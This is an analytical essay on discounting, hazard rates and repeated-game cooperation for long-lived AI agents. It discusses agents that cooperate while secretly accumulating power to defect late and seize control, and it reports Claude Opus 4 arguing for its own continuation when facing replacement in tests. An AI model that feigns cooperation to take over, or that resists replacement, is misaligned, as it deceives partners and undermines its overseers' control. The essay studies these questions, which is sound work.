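# Indefinite lifespans, patience and the shadow of the future for artificial agents

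## Discounting, repeated games and the question about undying agents

Time discounting means giving an outcome less weight because it comes later. Economists use it to study saving and investment. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, use it to work out when self-interested parties will keep an agreement. The people and governments they usually study die, retire or lose office. An artificial agent, a software system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, need not age or give way to a new generation, so it could in principle still be affected by today's choices several hundred years from now.

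Suppose two such agents each run half of a continental power grid and expect to deal with each other for centuries. Every year, each can honour their sharing agreement or quietly draw more than its share. Cheating might bring an agent a small gain this year but lose it centuries of cooperation, which is a reason to comply. But an agent might also honour the agreement for a hundred years while building the means to take over the other half of the grid, after which no partner would remain to punish it. Whether such agents would make reliable partners or patient rivals depends on how much weight they give to the distant future and on what a betrayal can achieve.

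### The weight of later payoffs

The standard way to express that weight is the discounted-utility model, which the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1937. An agent in this model has a discount rate, ρ, the yearly percentage by which it marks down later payoffs. It also has a discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one period later, relative to the same payoff now. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), the weight on a payoff k periods away is (1/(1+ρ))^k, so δ equals 1/(1+ρ) when each period is a year. A patient agent has a low discount rate and therefore a δ close to 1.

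At a discount rate of 1% a year, 100 units due in 50 years are worth 100/1.01^50 today, or about 61 units. At 5% they are worth about 9. Because the discount compounds, the gap is much smaller for 100 units due in one year, which are worth about 99 at 1% and 95 at 5%.

Agents in a long relationship receive a stream of payoffs, so the value of the whole stream matters more than that of any one payoff. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now and never ending, is worth S = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …. The terms after the first are the same series multiplied by δ, so S = 1 + δS, and therefore S = 1/(1−δ). This total is finite even though the stream is endless, and it rises steeply as δ approaches 1.

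| Discount rate | δ | Value today of 100 units in 50 years | Value today of 100 units in 300 years | Value today of 1 unit every year for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.952 | 8.7 | less than 0.001 | 21 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 60.8 | 5.1 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 95.1 | 74.1 | 1,001 |

An agent's time horizon is how far ahead outcomes still carry real weight in its choices. The model has no sharp cut-off, but a rough measure is the time it takes for a payoff to fall to half its present weight. That is about 14 years at an annual discount rate of 5%, 70 years at 1% and nearly 700 years at 0.1%. For an agent that discounts at 5%, the centuries ahead on the power grid hardly matter, however long it lasts.

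In AI testing, "time horizon" usually refers to the length of the tasks a model can complete, rather than how far ahead it cares about. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, the testing organisation where they worked, tracks this figure for new models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it as a measure of task difficulty. The figure does not measure how long a system can work unattended. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The ability to complete long tasks and concern for the distant future need not go together. A model that finishes a month-long programming job may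 give no weight to anything that happens after the job is done.

### Hazard

Agents have another reason to discount the future: they may not be there to benefit from it. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the agent, its goal or the relationship ends. The Scottish economist John Rae made this point in 1834, observing that people in safe occupations and healthy countries save more than people whose lives are in danger. "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals," he wrote. Frederick and colleagues, who quote him, distinguish this motive from impatience by using "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for the preference for having a benefit sooner.

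The two motives combine into a single discount factor. If an agent has a discount rate ρ, faces a yearly hazard h, and places no value on payoffs that come after the hazard has struck, it weights next year's payoff by (1−h)/(1+ρ). For example, an agent with no impatience (ρ = 0) and a 5% yearly hazard values 100 units due in 50 years at 100 × 0.95^50, or about 8 units. An agent with no hazard and a 5% discount rate would value them slightly more, so an observer would find it hard to tell the two agents apart.

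For this reason, a long potential lifespan does not determine how patient an agent is. Even if an agent does not age, its operators may shut it down or retrain it toward a different goal, its hardware may fail, or its partner may disappear. The next section discusses how large these risks are and whether an agent would care about results that arrive after its own end.

A constant discount rate is also an assumption. Samuelson, who introduced the model, called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of this form. In the experiments and field studies that Frederick and colleagues reviewed, estimated rates varied enormously, and nearly every assumption of the model failed to describe people's behaviour in at least some situations. One common departure is a rate that declines further into the future, so that a year's delay matters much more if it starts today than if it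 starts in a decade. The formula remains in use because it is simple and makes the effect of patience easy to isolate. An artificial agent will not necessarily follow it, although a designer could write it into one.

### The prisoner's dilemma and what repetition changes

Game theorists usually study the temptation to break an agreement through the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the Rand Corporation invented in about 1950. Each of two players chooses either to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984):

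| Own choice | Own payoff if the other cooperates | Own payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting brings a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

Defection means breaking a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain. An agent defects if it draws too much power from the shared grid for one year, and also if it permanently seizes the whole grid. Every defection in the table is of the milder kind, because both players face the same choices and payoffs again in the next round.

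The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when the same two players meet repeatedly, each can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves, and so induce cooperation later. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who betrays a cooperating partner gains 2 units at once (5 instead of 3). If the partner defects from then on, the betrayer loses 2 units in every later round (1 instead of 3). Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on δ.

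The term "shadow of the future", for this influence of expected later dealings on present conduct, comes from Axelrod's book. He argued that cooperation is stable only if the future casts a large enough shadow. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) brought the phrase into the study of international relations as one of three circumstances that affect whether states cooperate. The other two are the states' payoffs and the number of states.

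Axelrod gave two reasons why the next move always counts for less than the present one. Players value later payoffs less, and they may not meet again, because one of them moves away, changes jobs, dies or goes bankrupt. These reasons correspond to the discount rate and the hazard rate, and he combined them into a single parameter, w, which plays the same role as the discount factor δ. Laboratory researchers rely on the same equivalence. They cannot make volunteers wait for decades, so they set a continuation probability, the chance that the game goes on to another round, and use it in place of the discount factor.

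The end of the game must also be uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it, because they have no later cooperation to protect. Since both can foresee this, cooperation in the round before cannot be rewarded either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thought this objection had limited importance for international relations, because governments do not generally know when they will deal with each other for the last time. An agent without a natural lifespan is in a similar position, unless its operators have set a date for its retirement.

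Repetition does not help in every game. In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face, but a collision is the worst result for both. In a single round, each driver has a strong reason to swerve. Oye pointed out that in a repeated game a driver may hold course now to build a reputation for never swerving and so force the other to give way in later rounds. Expecting later rounds can therefore make the current one more dangerous, although a credible policy of responding in kind can offset this effect.

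### Commitment problems

Agents with opposed interests can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100 units, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. Each side then expects 40 units from a fight, so any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both.

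A commitment problem arises when such a deal exists but the sides cannot trust each other to keep it later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, identified this as one of the main ways rational states can end up at war. A side that is growing stronger can promise today to respect an even split, but once it is stronger than the other side it will do better by demanding more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The other side, foreseeing this, may choose to fight while its chances are still even. Fearon argued that both sides would prefer a settlement if the rising side could bind its future conduct, so the growth in power does not cause such a war by itself.

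### Two conjectures

Two opposed conjectures follow about agents with very long horizons.

The reciprocity conjecture is that long horizons favour cooperation. An agent with a δ close to 1 discounts later rounds only slightly, so a partner's lasting refusal to cooperate is a heavy penalty for any short-lived gain. The folk theorem, a result about endlessly repeated games, formally supports the conjecture by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, among many other outcomes, through the threat of punishment. Axelrod held that cooperation depends more on the durability of a relationship than on trust. His best-known example is the western front of the First World War, where small opposing units that faced each other across the same ground for long periods often refrained from shooting to kill, against orders from their high commands, because each side could retaliate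 if the other broke the understanding.

The accumulation conjecture is that long horizons favour gathering strength and defecting late. An agent with a δ close to 1 also gives almost full weight to the distant returns from a permanent victory, so it can save, grow and wait until victory is likely. In the meantime it would cooperate, with either the intention or a standing incentive to defect once defection yields more. Some formal models of conflict find that patience makes fighting more attractive. Oye's account of repeated games is consistent with this, because it requires each round to leave later payoffs roughly unchanged. He observed that a surprise attack, where attackers have the advantage over defenders, resembles a game played once, because the attack changes the options and payoffs in every later round.

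A high δ does not settle which conjecture is right, because the factor 1/(1−δ) multiplies a steady return from cooperation and a steady return from conquest alike. The conjectures differ over the agents' circumstances, namely whether anyone able to punish a betrayal would remain after it, whether partners would detect the preparations in time, and whether waiting makes the eventual attack stronger or weaker. A hundred years of honoured agreements on the power grid would be consistent with either conjecture.

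## Whether an agent that does not age will be patient

Both conjectures concern agents that give real weight to distant outcomes. The argument for expecting this of a machine that does not age has three steps. Such a machine runs little risk of ending, an agent at little risk of ending has little reason to discount the future, and an agent that discounts little has a long time horizon. These steps look plausible for humans, who would presumably save more if they expected to live to 500, but each can fail for an artificial agent.

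### Ageless and safe

Ageing, in the statistical sense, means that the hazard rate rises with age. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, for the United States in 2023, puts the chance of dying within a year at about 1 in 8,000 for a boy of 10, 1 in 320 for a man of 40 and 1 in 18 for a man of 80. An ageless agent has a hazard rate that does not rise, but the constant rate could be high or low. Suppose four agents feel no impatience and each keeps one of these human risks for ever:

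| Constant yearly risk of ending | Age of a US male with that risk | Average life | Value today of 100 units in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125% | 10 | 8,000 years | 99.4 |
| 0.31% | 40 | 320 years | 85.6 |
| 5.6% | 80 | 17 years | 5.7 |
| 52% | 107 | 1.4 years | less than 0.001 |

None of the four ages, yet the last has almost no reason to plan beyond a few years. Some human beings may be in its position. *Human mortality at extreme age*, an analysis of Italian, French and international records, found that a constant hazard fits the data well after age 108, with a 49% chance of surviving each further year. If that is right, people of 108 have stopped ageing in the statistical sense and are still in great danger. (In the Social Security table the risk goes on rising, to 93% at age 119.)

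Commercial AI models do not last long in service either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the retirement dates of the company's Claude models, after which requests to them fail, and endoflife.date, which tracks software support periods, gives their release dates. By early December 2026, 20 Claude models had been retired, after an average of about 17 months. The seven of those released since October 2024 lasted about 13 months. OpenAI's models have similar lifespans. A list of shutdowns in *Clarification needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, 16 months after its release.

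If a model with an average life of 18 months faced a constant hazard, its chance of lasting any given year would be e^(−12/18), or about 51%, which is about the same as for an American aged 106 or 107.

The hazard of retirement has not been constant, however. Of the 20 retired Claude models, 19 lasted at least a year (the other missed by five days) and only two lasted two years. A new model is therefore very likely to last one year and unlikely to last two, although the count omits models still in service, which will raise the average lifespan a little. For most current models, the earliest retirement date Anthropic gives is exactly one year after release. In this respect commercial models do age, and much faster than people. Although their software does not wear out, newer models need the computing capacity they use.

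### What remains when death is removed

Suppose an agent really is safe. The next step of the argument holds that it would then discount very little. The standard treatment of the link between death and discounting is Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Yaari considered a person who has to decide how fast to spend their savings without knowing when they will die. In the simplest case, as Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, set it out, the person has no wish to leave anything to heirs and maximises

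∫ e^(−ρt) · p(t) · u(c(t)) dt,

where c(t) is spending at time t, u is the satisfaction it brings, ρ is the person's own impatience and p(t) is the probability of still being alive. With a constant hazard h, p(t) is e^(−ht), and the weight on time t becomes e^(−(ρ+h)t), so the two reasons to discount simply add up.

Removing death therefore removes h but leaves ρ unchanged. If a person with an impatience (ρ) of 3% a year and a mortality rate (h) of 2% a year became immortal, their discount rate would fall from 5% to 3%, and the time it takes a payoff to lose half its weight would rise from about 14 years to about 23. A benefit 300 years away would still have only about 0.01% of the weight of an immediate one. So an immortal agent is patient only if its ρ is also low.

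Several economists and anthropologists have traced ρ in humans to natural selection. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), supposed that evolution leaves people indifferent between choices that pass on their genes equally well. A benefit that arrives a generation late typically goes to a child, who carries half of the parent's genes, so the benefit must be twice as large to count the same. Doubling once per generation is a rate of about 2% a year. Robson and Szentes, in a comment on that article also titled *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (2008), accepted the basic idea but showed that the 2% does not follow, partly because it relies on a kind of transfer between generations that need not arise.

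*The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) derives a different rate. In its basic model, selection favours people who discount at the death rate plus the population's growth rate. Someone who delays having a child may die first, and other people's descendants multiply in the meantime, so a later birth makes up a smaller share of the population.

In this model, ending death would not by itself lead people to evolve more patience. Suppose people die at 4% a year and the population is stable, so that they evolve to discount at 4%. If deaths ceased and birth rates stayed the same, the population would grow at 4% a year, and selection would still favour a discount rate of 4%. Robson and Samuelson note that changes in the death rate leave the evolved discount rate unchanged for this reason, and that people would discount future consumption even if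 they faced no uncertainty.

The predicted discount rates match people's only loosely. The paper cites estimates that yearly mortality during human evolution ran from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, with almost no population growth, while some studies of modern people find discount rates of 12 to 20%. It suggests that droughts, epidemics and other shared disasters explain part of the gap. A population that grows by half in good years and shrinks by half in bad ones will dwindle if the two are equally common, even though its average yearly growth is zero. When such shocks hit all ages equally, selection still sets the discount rate by average yearly growth, which is higher than the population's actual long-run growth.

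An artificial agent has no such ancestry, so these theories give no reason to expect it to be as impatient as humans, or to have any other particular discount rate. Its designers might specify a rate, or it might learn one from human writing. The growth term could matter again if agents copied themselves and competed for hardware. Selection would then tend to favour agents whose discount rate matched their population's growth rate, even if none of them ever ended.

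### Hazards an agent is unsure of

Yaari's sum is simplest when the agent knows its hazard rate. A new kind of agent probably would not. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that this uncertainty changes the shape of discounting, and Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, reproduce the argument. An agent that knows its hazard rate is λ gives a payoff at time t the weight e^(−λt). An agent that is unsure averages this weight over all the rates it considers possible. If it thinks low rates likelier than high ones, in the form of an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is

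∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt).

An agent that is uncertain about its hazard rate can discount hyperbolically, which is one form of the declining discount rate often seen in people. A known hazard of 5% a year leaves a payoff 50 years away with 8% of its value and one 300 years away with practically none. An uncertain hazard with a mean of 5% leaves them with 29% and 6%, because the agent will probably reach year 300 only if its hazard was low all along, and those cases dominate the average.

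Survival is therefore evidence of safety. In the same example, an agent that has lasted a century should revise its expected hazard from 5% a year to about 0.8%. Unlike a person, whose remaining years shrink with age, it becomes more patient as it gets older. An agent with a short expected life at the outset can thus have a long time horizon later, provided that the danger it faced really was uncertain and had no fixed date, unlike a scheduled retirement.

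Yaari's simple addition also fails if the hazard changes unpredictably and the agent can respond to news about it. Huang and colleagues solved this case for retired people. The effect on initial spending depended on how strongly a person disliked risk. It was zero under logarithmic utility, a standard case, and fairly small in their numerical examples.

### What has to survive

The retirement figures measure when public service ends, but the agent may continue after that. A running instance of a model, such as one conversation or one programming job, may last minutes or days. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its behaviour, are stored in a file that can outlast any instance. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company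 exists. It has also begun to keep some access open after retirement. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model formally retired on 5 January 2026 but remained available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service. OpenAI defines "shutdown" only as the point when a model stops accepting requests through its standard interface. A stored model can be brought back into use, but it achieves nothing while it is in storage, and a promise that lasts as long as a company is subject to that company's hazard rate.

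Copies protect an agent against some dangers but not others. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) draws this distinction for people, separating a yearly risk m of individual death from a yearly risk M of human extinction. A purely selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M, while a person who values the welfare of a whole dynasty, in which births make up for deaths, discounts at M alone. Having children can hedge against a parent's own death, but not against an event that kills everyone.

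The same arithmetic applies to copies of a program. Suppose that each year a given copy has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 0.5% chance that something, such as a shared fault, destroys every copy. A copy that values only its own payoffs gives a payoff in 50 years 0.4% of its full weight. If it values the other copies' payoffs equally, and someone replaces the copies that fail, the figure is 78%. Software may even hedge better than people do. Growiec and Prettner observe that reproduction offsets death only partly in genetic terms, because a child carries about half of each parent's genome, whereas a program can be duplicated in full.

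Their main conclusion is that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. Halving a yearly extinction risk of 1% extends the expected future from about 100 years to about 200, while halving a risk of 10% extends it only from about 10 years to about 20. By this reasoning, an agent that expects its whole line to end soon would have little to gain from making that line safer.

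All these calculations assume that payoffs stop mattering to an agent once it has ended. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) state this assumption explicitly in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, writing that discounting by a fixed factor makes sense for an agent that may die at each step and does "not care about the future after death". But many goals concern what happens after the agent has ended. An agent that wants as much forest as possible in the year 2300 has no reason to value the trees less because it will not be running then, although it does lose its influence over the result when it ends.

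An agent that cares about outcomes in this way can regard a successor with the same goal as its own survival, and a change of goal as its end, even if its hardware, memory and name stay the same. Suppose a developer replaces a model every 18 months, and each replacement has a 99% chance of preserving the goal. After 50 years and more than 30 replacements, the chance that the goal has been preserved is about 72%. If the developer instead kept one model running indefinitely but retrained it toward a new goal every year, each goal would last only a year. Expecting to be replaced may also affect when an agent with hostile aims would choose to act.

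A little evidence suggests that models distinguish between these cases. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially if the new model did not share its values. Claude Opus 3, interviewed before its retirement, said it was at peace with the decision but hoped that its "spark" would endure in future models. Both responses fit an agent that cares more about its values than about its weights, but they also fit a model that repeats what human characters say in such situations. Anthropic also cautions that the context of retirement interviews can bias the answers.

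Lifespan and patience can therefore come in any combination:

| | Patient | Impatient |
|---|---|---|
| **Mortal** | A model that will retire next year, wants more forest in 2300 and expects its successor to want the same | A model that will retire next year and values only the rewards it collects itself |
| **Undying** | A widely copied system that discounts at 0.1% a year | A controller that runs for centuries and maximises only the current day's output |

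The undying, impatient controller has a δ of 0 from one day to the next, so a longer life would give it more days but no reason to sacrifice anything today for tomorrow. The mortal, patient model, like a person who plants oak trees in old age, cares about results it will not live to see.

### From low discounting to a long horizon

A low discount rate gives distant payoffs more weight, almost by definition, but those payoffs affect a choice only if the agent can foresee that its options will lead to different ones. An agent's time horizon therefore depends on the choice it faces. An agent running a power grid might care about each of the next 200 years almost as much as the present one and still choose between two transformer suppliers on price and delivery date, because it will have scrapped either product long before the 200 years are up. But taking over the neighbouring grid could change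 every later year. A patient agent may therefore act like a short-sighted one in most of its daily business and differently in a few large decisions.

How patient an agent seems also depends on how fast it thinks. Suppose an agent runs 100 times faster than a human, so that it experiences 100 subjective years in one calendar year, and discounts at 1% per subjective year. A payoff one calendar year away then keeps only 1/1.01^100, or about 37%, of its value. Half the value is gone after about eight months, and a payoff ten calendar years away keeps less than a hundredth of 1%. A person with the same discount rate per subjective year would seem far more patient. If the agent's human partner takes a month to respond to a breach of their agreement, the agent waits more than eight subjective years for the response.

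Many hazards depend on calendar time, and for these the effect is reversed. An even chance of retirement within a calendar year is a risk of only 0.7% per subjective year for the fast agent, about the yearly risk of death for an American woman of 60. The fast agent has the same calendar time left as a slow agent but can do far more in it. A model in storage is at the other extreme, because no subjective time passes for it. If its impatience depends on subjective time, it would discount a reward 50 years away only for the risk that somebody deletes the file.

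Whether impatience would follow the agent's own clock depends on how its goal defines payoffs. A goal about the state of a forest in 2300 refers to a calendar date, and running the agent faster would not change when that date arrives. A goal of finishing each task in as few steps as possible depends on subjective time. A discount rate for an artificial agent therefore means little unless we know which clock it refers to.

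### An agent that does not discount at all

An agent with no impatience and no risk of ending would have a δ of exactly 1, which would make some decisions impossible to settle. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that improves without end, owned by someone who will live for ever. Whatever day the owner picks to drink it, the next day would be better. An owner who always chooses the better option never drinks the wine, which is the worst possible result.

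Lattimore and Hutter give a numerical example of the same kind of decision. An agent can take a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two steps, and so on toward 1. An agent with δ = 0.95 does best by taking it after three steps, and one with δ = 0.999 after 30. As δ approaches 1, the best time to take the reward gets later without limit, and at δ = 1 there is no best time. An agent that does not discount could still settle for a reward close to 1, such as the 0.99 available after 98 steps, but it would need a rule other than "choose the best option" to do so.

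Endless delay can also come from short-sightedness. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that considers only the present step and the next one, and weights the two equally. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. One step later the choice is between 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits again. It always plans to collect the reward at the next step and never does. A very long delay therefore does not by itself show that an agent is patient.

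A related difficulty is that, without discounting, 1 unit a year for ever and 2 units a year for ever both add up to infinity, though the second is plainly better. Economists and game theorists have proposed other ways to compare such streams. Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total is ahead from some date onward. This ranks 2 units a year above 1, but it cannot rank two streams whose running totals keep passing each other. It does not help with the wine either, because drinking later always overtakes drinking earlier. An agent that compared long-run averages instead would be indifferent between 1 unit a year starting now and the same income starting after a thousand years of nothing, because no finite stretch affects the long-run average.

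Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score for endless streams of payoffs can both treat any two dates alike and rise whenever a single payoff rises. Lattimore and Hutter allow an agent not to discount, but they consider only environments in which the rewards still available shrink toward zero whatever the agent does. This condition is enough to guarantee that a best plan exists.

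These puzzles arise only at a δ of exactly 1. If the wine's owner had even a one in a thousand chance each year of losing the bottle, there would be a best year to drink it. Every physical agent runs some such risk, so the more realistic concern is an agent with a δ just below 1, whose best plan may involve a very long wait.

### Discount factors in training

Many AI systems were trained with a discount factor. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and the training program usually multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is below 1. This factor has the same form as δ, but it does not necessarily measure how patient the finished system is.

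Developers often choose γ for other reasons. Fedus and colleagues note that its size affects how stable learning is, and that researchers have come to treat it as a setting to tune. It still roughly limits how far ahead rewards matter in training. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly count, and if a step lasts a tenth of a second, that is less than a minute. Even with γ = 1, the limit would usually be finite, because training usually takes place in episodes and nothing after an episode ends earns a reward.

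Like δ, γ can also stand for a hazard, with a chance of 1 − γ that the episode will stop at each step. Fedus and colleagues make this point, and also trained single networks to estimate the value of actions under many discount factors at once. This often improved on Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, in a standard set of Atari games. One network can thus hold estimates for several horizons, whichever one it uses to choose actions.

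The discount factor used in training, γ, does not determine what the trained system goes on to pursue. Suppose a developer trains a system with γ = 0.99 to manage a reservoir. It might learn to want the next few readings to be in range, or it might learn to want a full reservoir, a goal with no end date that could apply for centuries. Systems with these two goals could behave identically throughout training. Finding out how patient the system is therefore requires studying the choices it makes after training, as researchers have begun to do with language models.

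## How repeated dealings let patient agents cooperate

If an artificial agent gives weight to the future, the reciprocity conjecture predicts that it will keep its agreements, because its partner can withdraw cooperation later. Game theorists can calculate how much weight is enough. The required weight is surprisingly small when two partners meet often and have little to gain by cheating. It is much larger when they have a lot to gain, when breaches take a long time to discover, or when they rarely meet.

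### The grim-trigger threshold

A player who follows the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other side defects, and then never cooperates again. Suppose someone faces such a partner in the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, where mutual cooperation pays each side 3 a round, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. Cooperating for ever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ).

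Defecting now brings 5 at once and at most 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. Delaying the defection does not change the answer, because the player faces the same choice in every round. The threat is also credible, since a player who expects the other to defect from now on does best by defecting too.

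A player with a δ of 0.5 is not very patient, since a payoff loses half its weight each round. An agent that discounts at 5% a year would meet this threshold even with rounds 14 years apart. Short-lived agents can meet it too if they deal with each other often. A model with a constant hazard and an average life of 18 months, as in the previous section, has a 51% chance of surviving any given year. It would barely meet the threshold with yearly rounds, but with weekly rounds its δ would be about 0.99.

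Further patience matters when there is more to gain from defecting. An agent will keep cooperating if the one-off gain from defecting is no more than δ/(1−δ) times what it would lose in each later round. Because δ = 1/(1+ρ), this multiple equals 1/ρ. An agent that discounts at 5% a year would turn down a gain worth up to 20 years of lost cooperation, and one that discounts at 0.1% would turn down up to 1,000 years' worth. A grid operator that has to trust its neighbour with something valuable has good reason to prefer a patient neighbour, provided it could still withhold cooperation after a betrayal.

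### Tit-for-tat

Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, is more forgiving. It won both computer tournaments that Axelrod organised around 1980. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, record that 14 game theorists entered the first, in which the games had a fixed length. The second had 62 entries and a continuation probability of 0.99654, which gave each game an even chance of going beyond 200 rounds.

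Tit-for-tat's punishment is milder, so it deters only more patient players. Someone facing tit-for-tat could alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That stream is worth 5/(1−δ²), which is more than the 3/(1−δ) from constant cooperation when δ is below 2/3. When both players use tit-for-tat, a single accidental defection makes them take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Tit-for-tat's victories also depended on which other programs entered, so they do not show that it is the best strategy in general.

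### The folk theorem

The folk theorem extends the reasoning behind grim trigger to almost any repeated game. It concerns lists v = (v₁, …, vₙ) of each player's average payoff per round. A list is feasible if the players could produce it by some mixture of moves. Player i's minmax payoff, m_i, is the lowest payoff the others can hold player i to when player i responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, since a player can always defect.

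Let V* be the set of feasible lists in which every player gets at least m_i. As Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, states the theorem, if all players see every move and V* has a non-empty interior, then:

for every v in the interior of V*, there is some δ* < 1 such that, for every δ > δ*, a subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players v.

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy, whatever has happened so far. This rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. The condition on V* ensures, roughly, that the group can reward or punish each player separately. James Friedman proved a simpler case in 1971, in which players punish a breach by returning to how they would play a single round, as in grim trigger. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved the general version in 1986.

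The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium at any δ. Two agents could also settle into a lopsided five-round cycle, in which one defects in three rounds while the other cooperates, and both cooperate in the remaining two. The favoured agent would average 4.2 a round and the other 1.2. The disadvantaged agent would accept this because refusing would leave it with 1. Grim trigger can sustain this arrangement only if δ is at least about 0.95, whereas equal cooperation needs only 0.5. More patient agents can therefore sustain more lopsided arrangements as well as resist larger temptations.

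The theorem assumes that the players recognise each other, see what the others did, remain able to punish, face the same payoffs in every round and don't know of any last round. Any of these conditions might fail for artificial agents. For instance, if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rose from 5 to 25, the threshold for δ would rise to 22/24, or about 0.92.

### Detecting a breach

Suppose one agent can draw too much power for k rounds before its partner notices. It collects 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after that, so the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With yearly rounds, an agent that discounts at 5% would comply only if its partner could detect cheating within 14 years. An agent that discounts at 1% would comply even if detection took up to 69 years. Slow detection is therefore less of a problem with patient agents, as long as they expect to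 be caught eventually.

Patience can also make up for poor evidence. Wolitzky notes that even an almost uninformative signal can deter cheating if δ is high enough, because a small change in the chance of punishment matters when the punishment is severe. But players need more patience when a single measurement covers more of them. With N players and K bits of information about their behaviour in each round, incentives to cooperate almost vanish when (1−δ)N/K is very large. If ten thousand agents drew on one reservoir and could see only its total level, they would need extreme patience to restrain one another. A meter for each agent would let them do so without extreme patience.

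Software agents could have an advantage here, since they can keep complete logs and let their partners read them. This helps only if the partners have reason to believe the logs are complete.

### Cheap new names

A partner can hold a betrayal against an agent only if it recognises that agent when they next meet, and software can often change its name easily. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem on the early internet, where people expelled from one support group for faking illnesses joined another under a new name.

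In Friedman and Resnick's model, a fraction α of the players leaves after each round, newcomers replace them, and the remaining players meet at random. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. A cheat who took a new name would face those defections again. True newcomers face them too, although they have done nothing wrong. The resulting loss is α/(2−α) of what full cooperation would produce, which is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.5% if a hundredth leave. They proved that no equilibrium does substantially better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes.

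By this measure, long-lived agents that keep their names would lose little to suspicion of newcomers. Agents would lose much more if their operators started a new instance, with a new name, for every job.

Friedman and Resnick also proposed a remedy, in which an intermediary issues each person only one name per community, using encryption so that nobody can link the name to the person. People who use such a name give up the chance to start over under a new one, which makes full cooperation possible again. The scheme relies on each player having a single true identity. A program that anyone can copy has no such identity, so the intermediary would probably have to issue names to the people or companies that run the programs.

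Suppose a thousand copies of an agent trade under one name, and one of them is about to shut down. If it cares only about its own payoffs, it has a reason to cheat, because the other copies will bear the punishment. But if it values their payoffs as much as its own, the shared name makes it more careful than a single agent would be, because one betrayal puts a thousand relationships at risk.

### Undying strangers

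Betrayal can still benefit an immortal agent if its next meeting with the victim is far enough off. In a finite group whose members never die and keep meeting at random, any two members will meet again infinitely often, but in a group of N they meet only once every N−1 rounds on average. If only the victim punishes, the defector gains 2 now and loses 2 at each later meeting with that victim, so cooperation is worthwhile only if δ/(1−δ) ≥ N−1. For a group of 1,001, δ must be at least 0.999. If rounds are a year apart, the agents' discount rate can be no more than 0.1% a year. If rounds are a day apart, the limit is 0.1% a day, or about 44% a year, which requires little patience.

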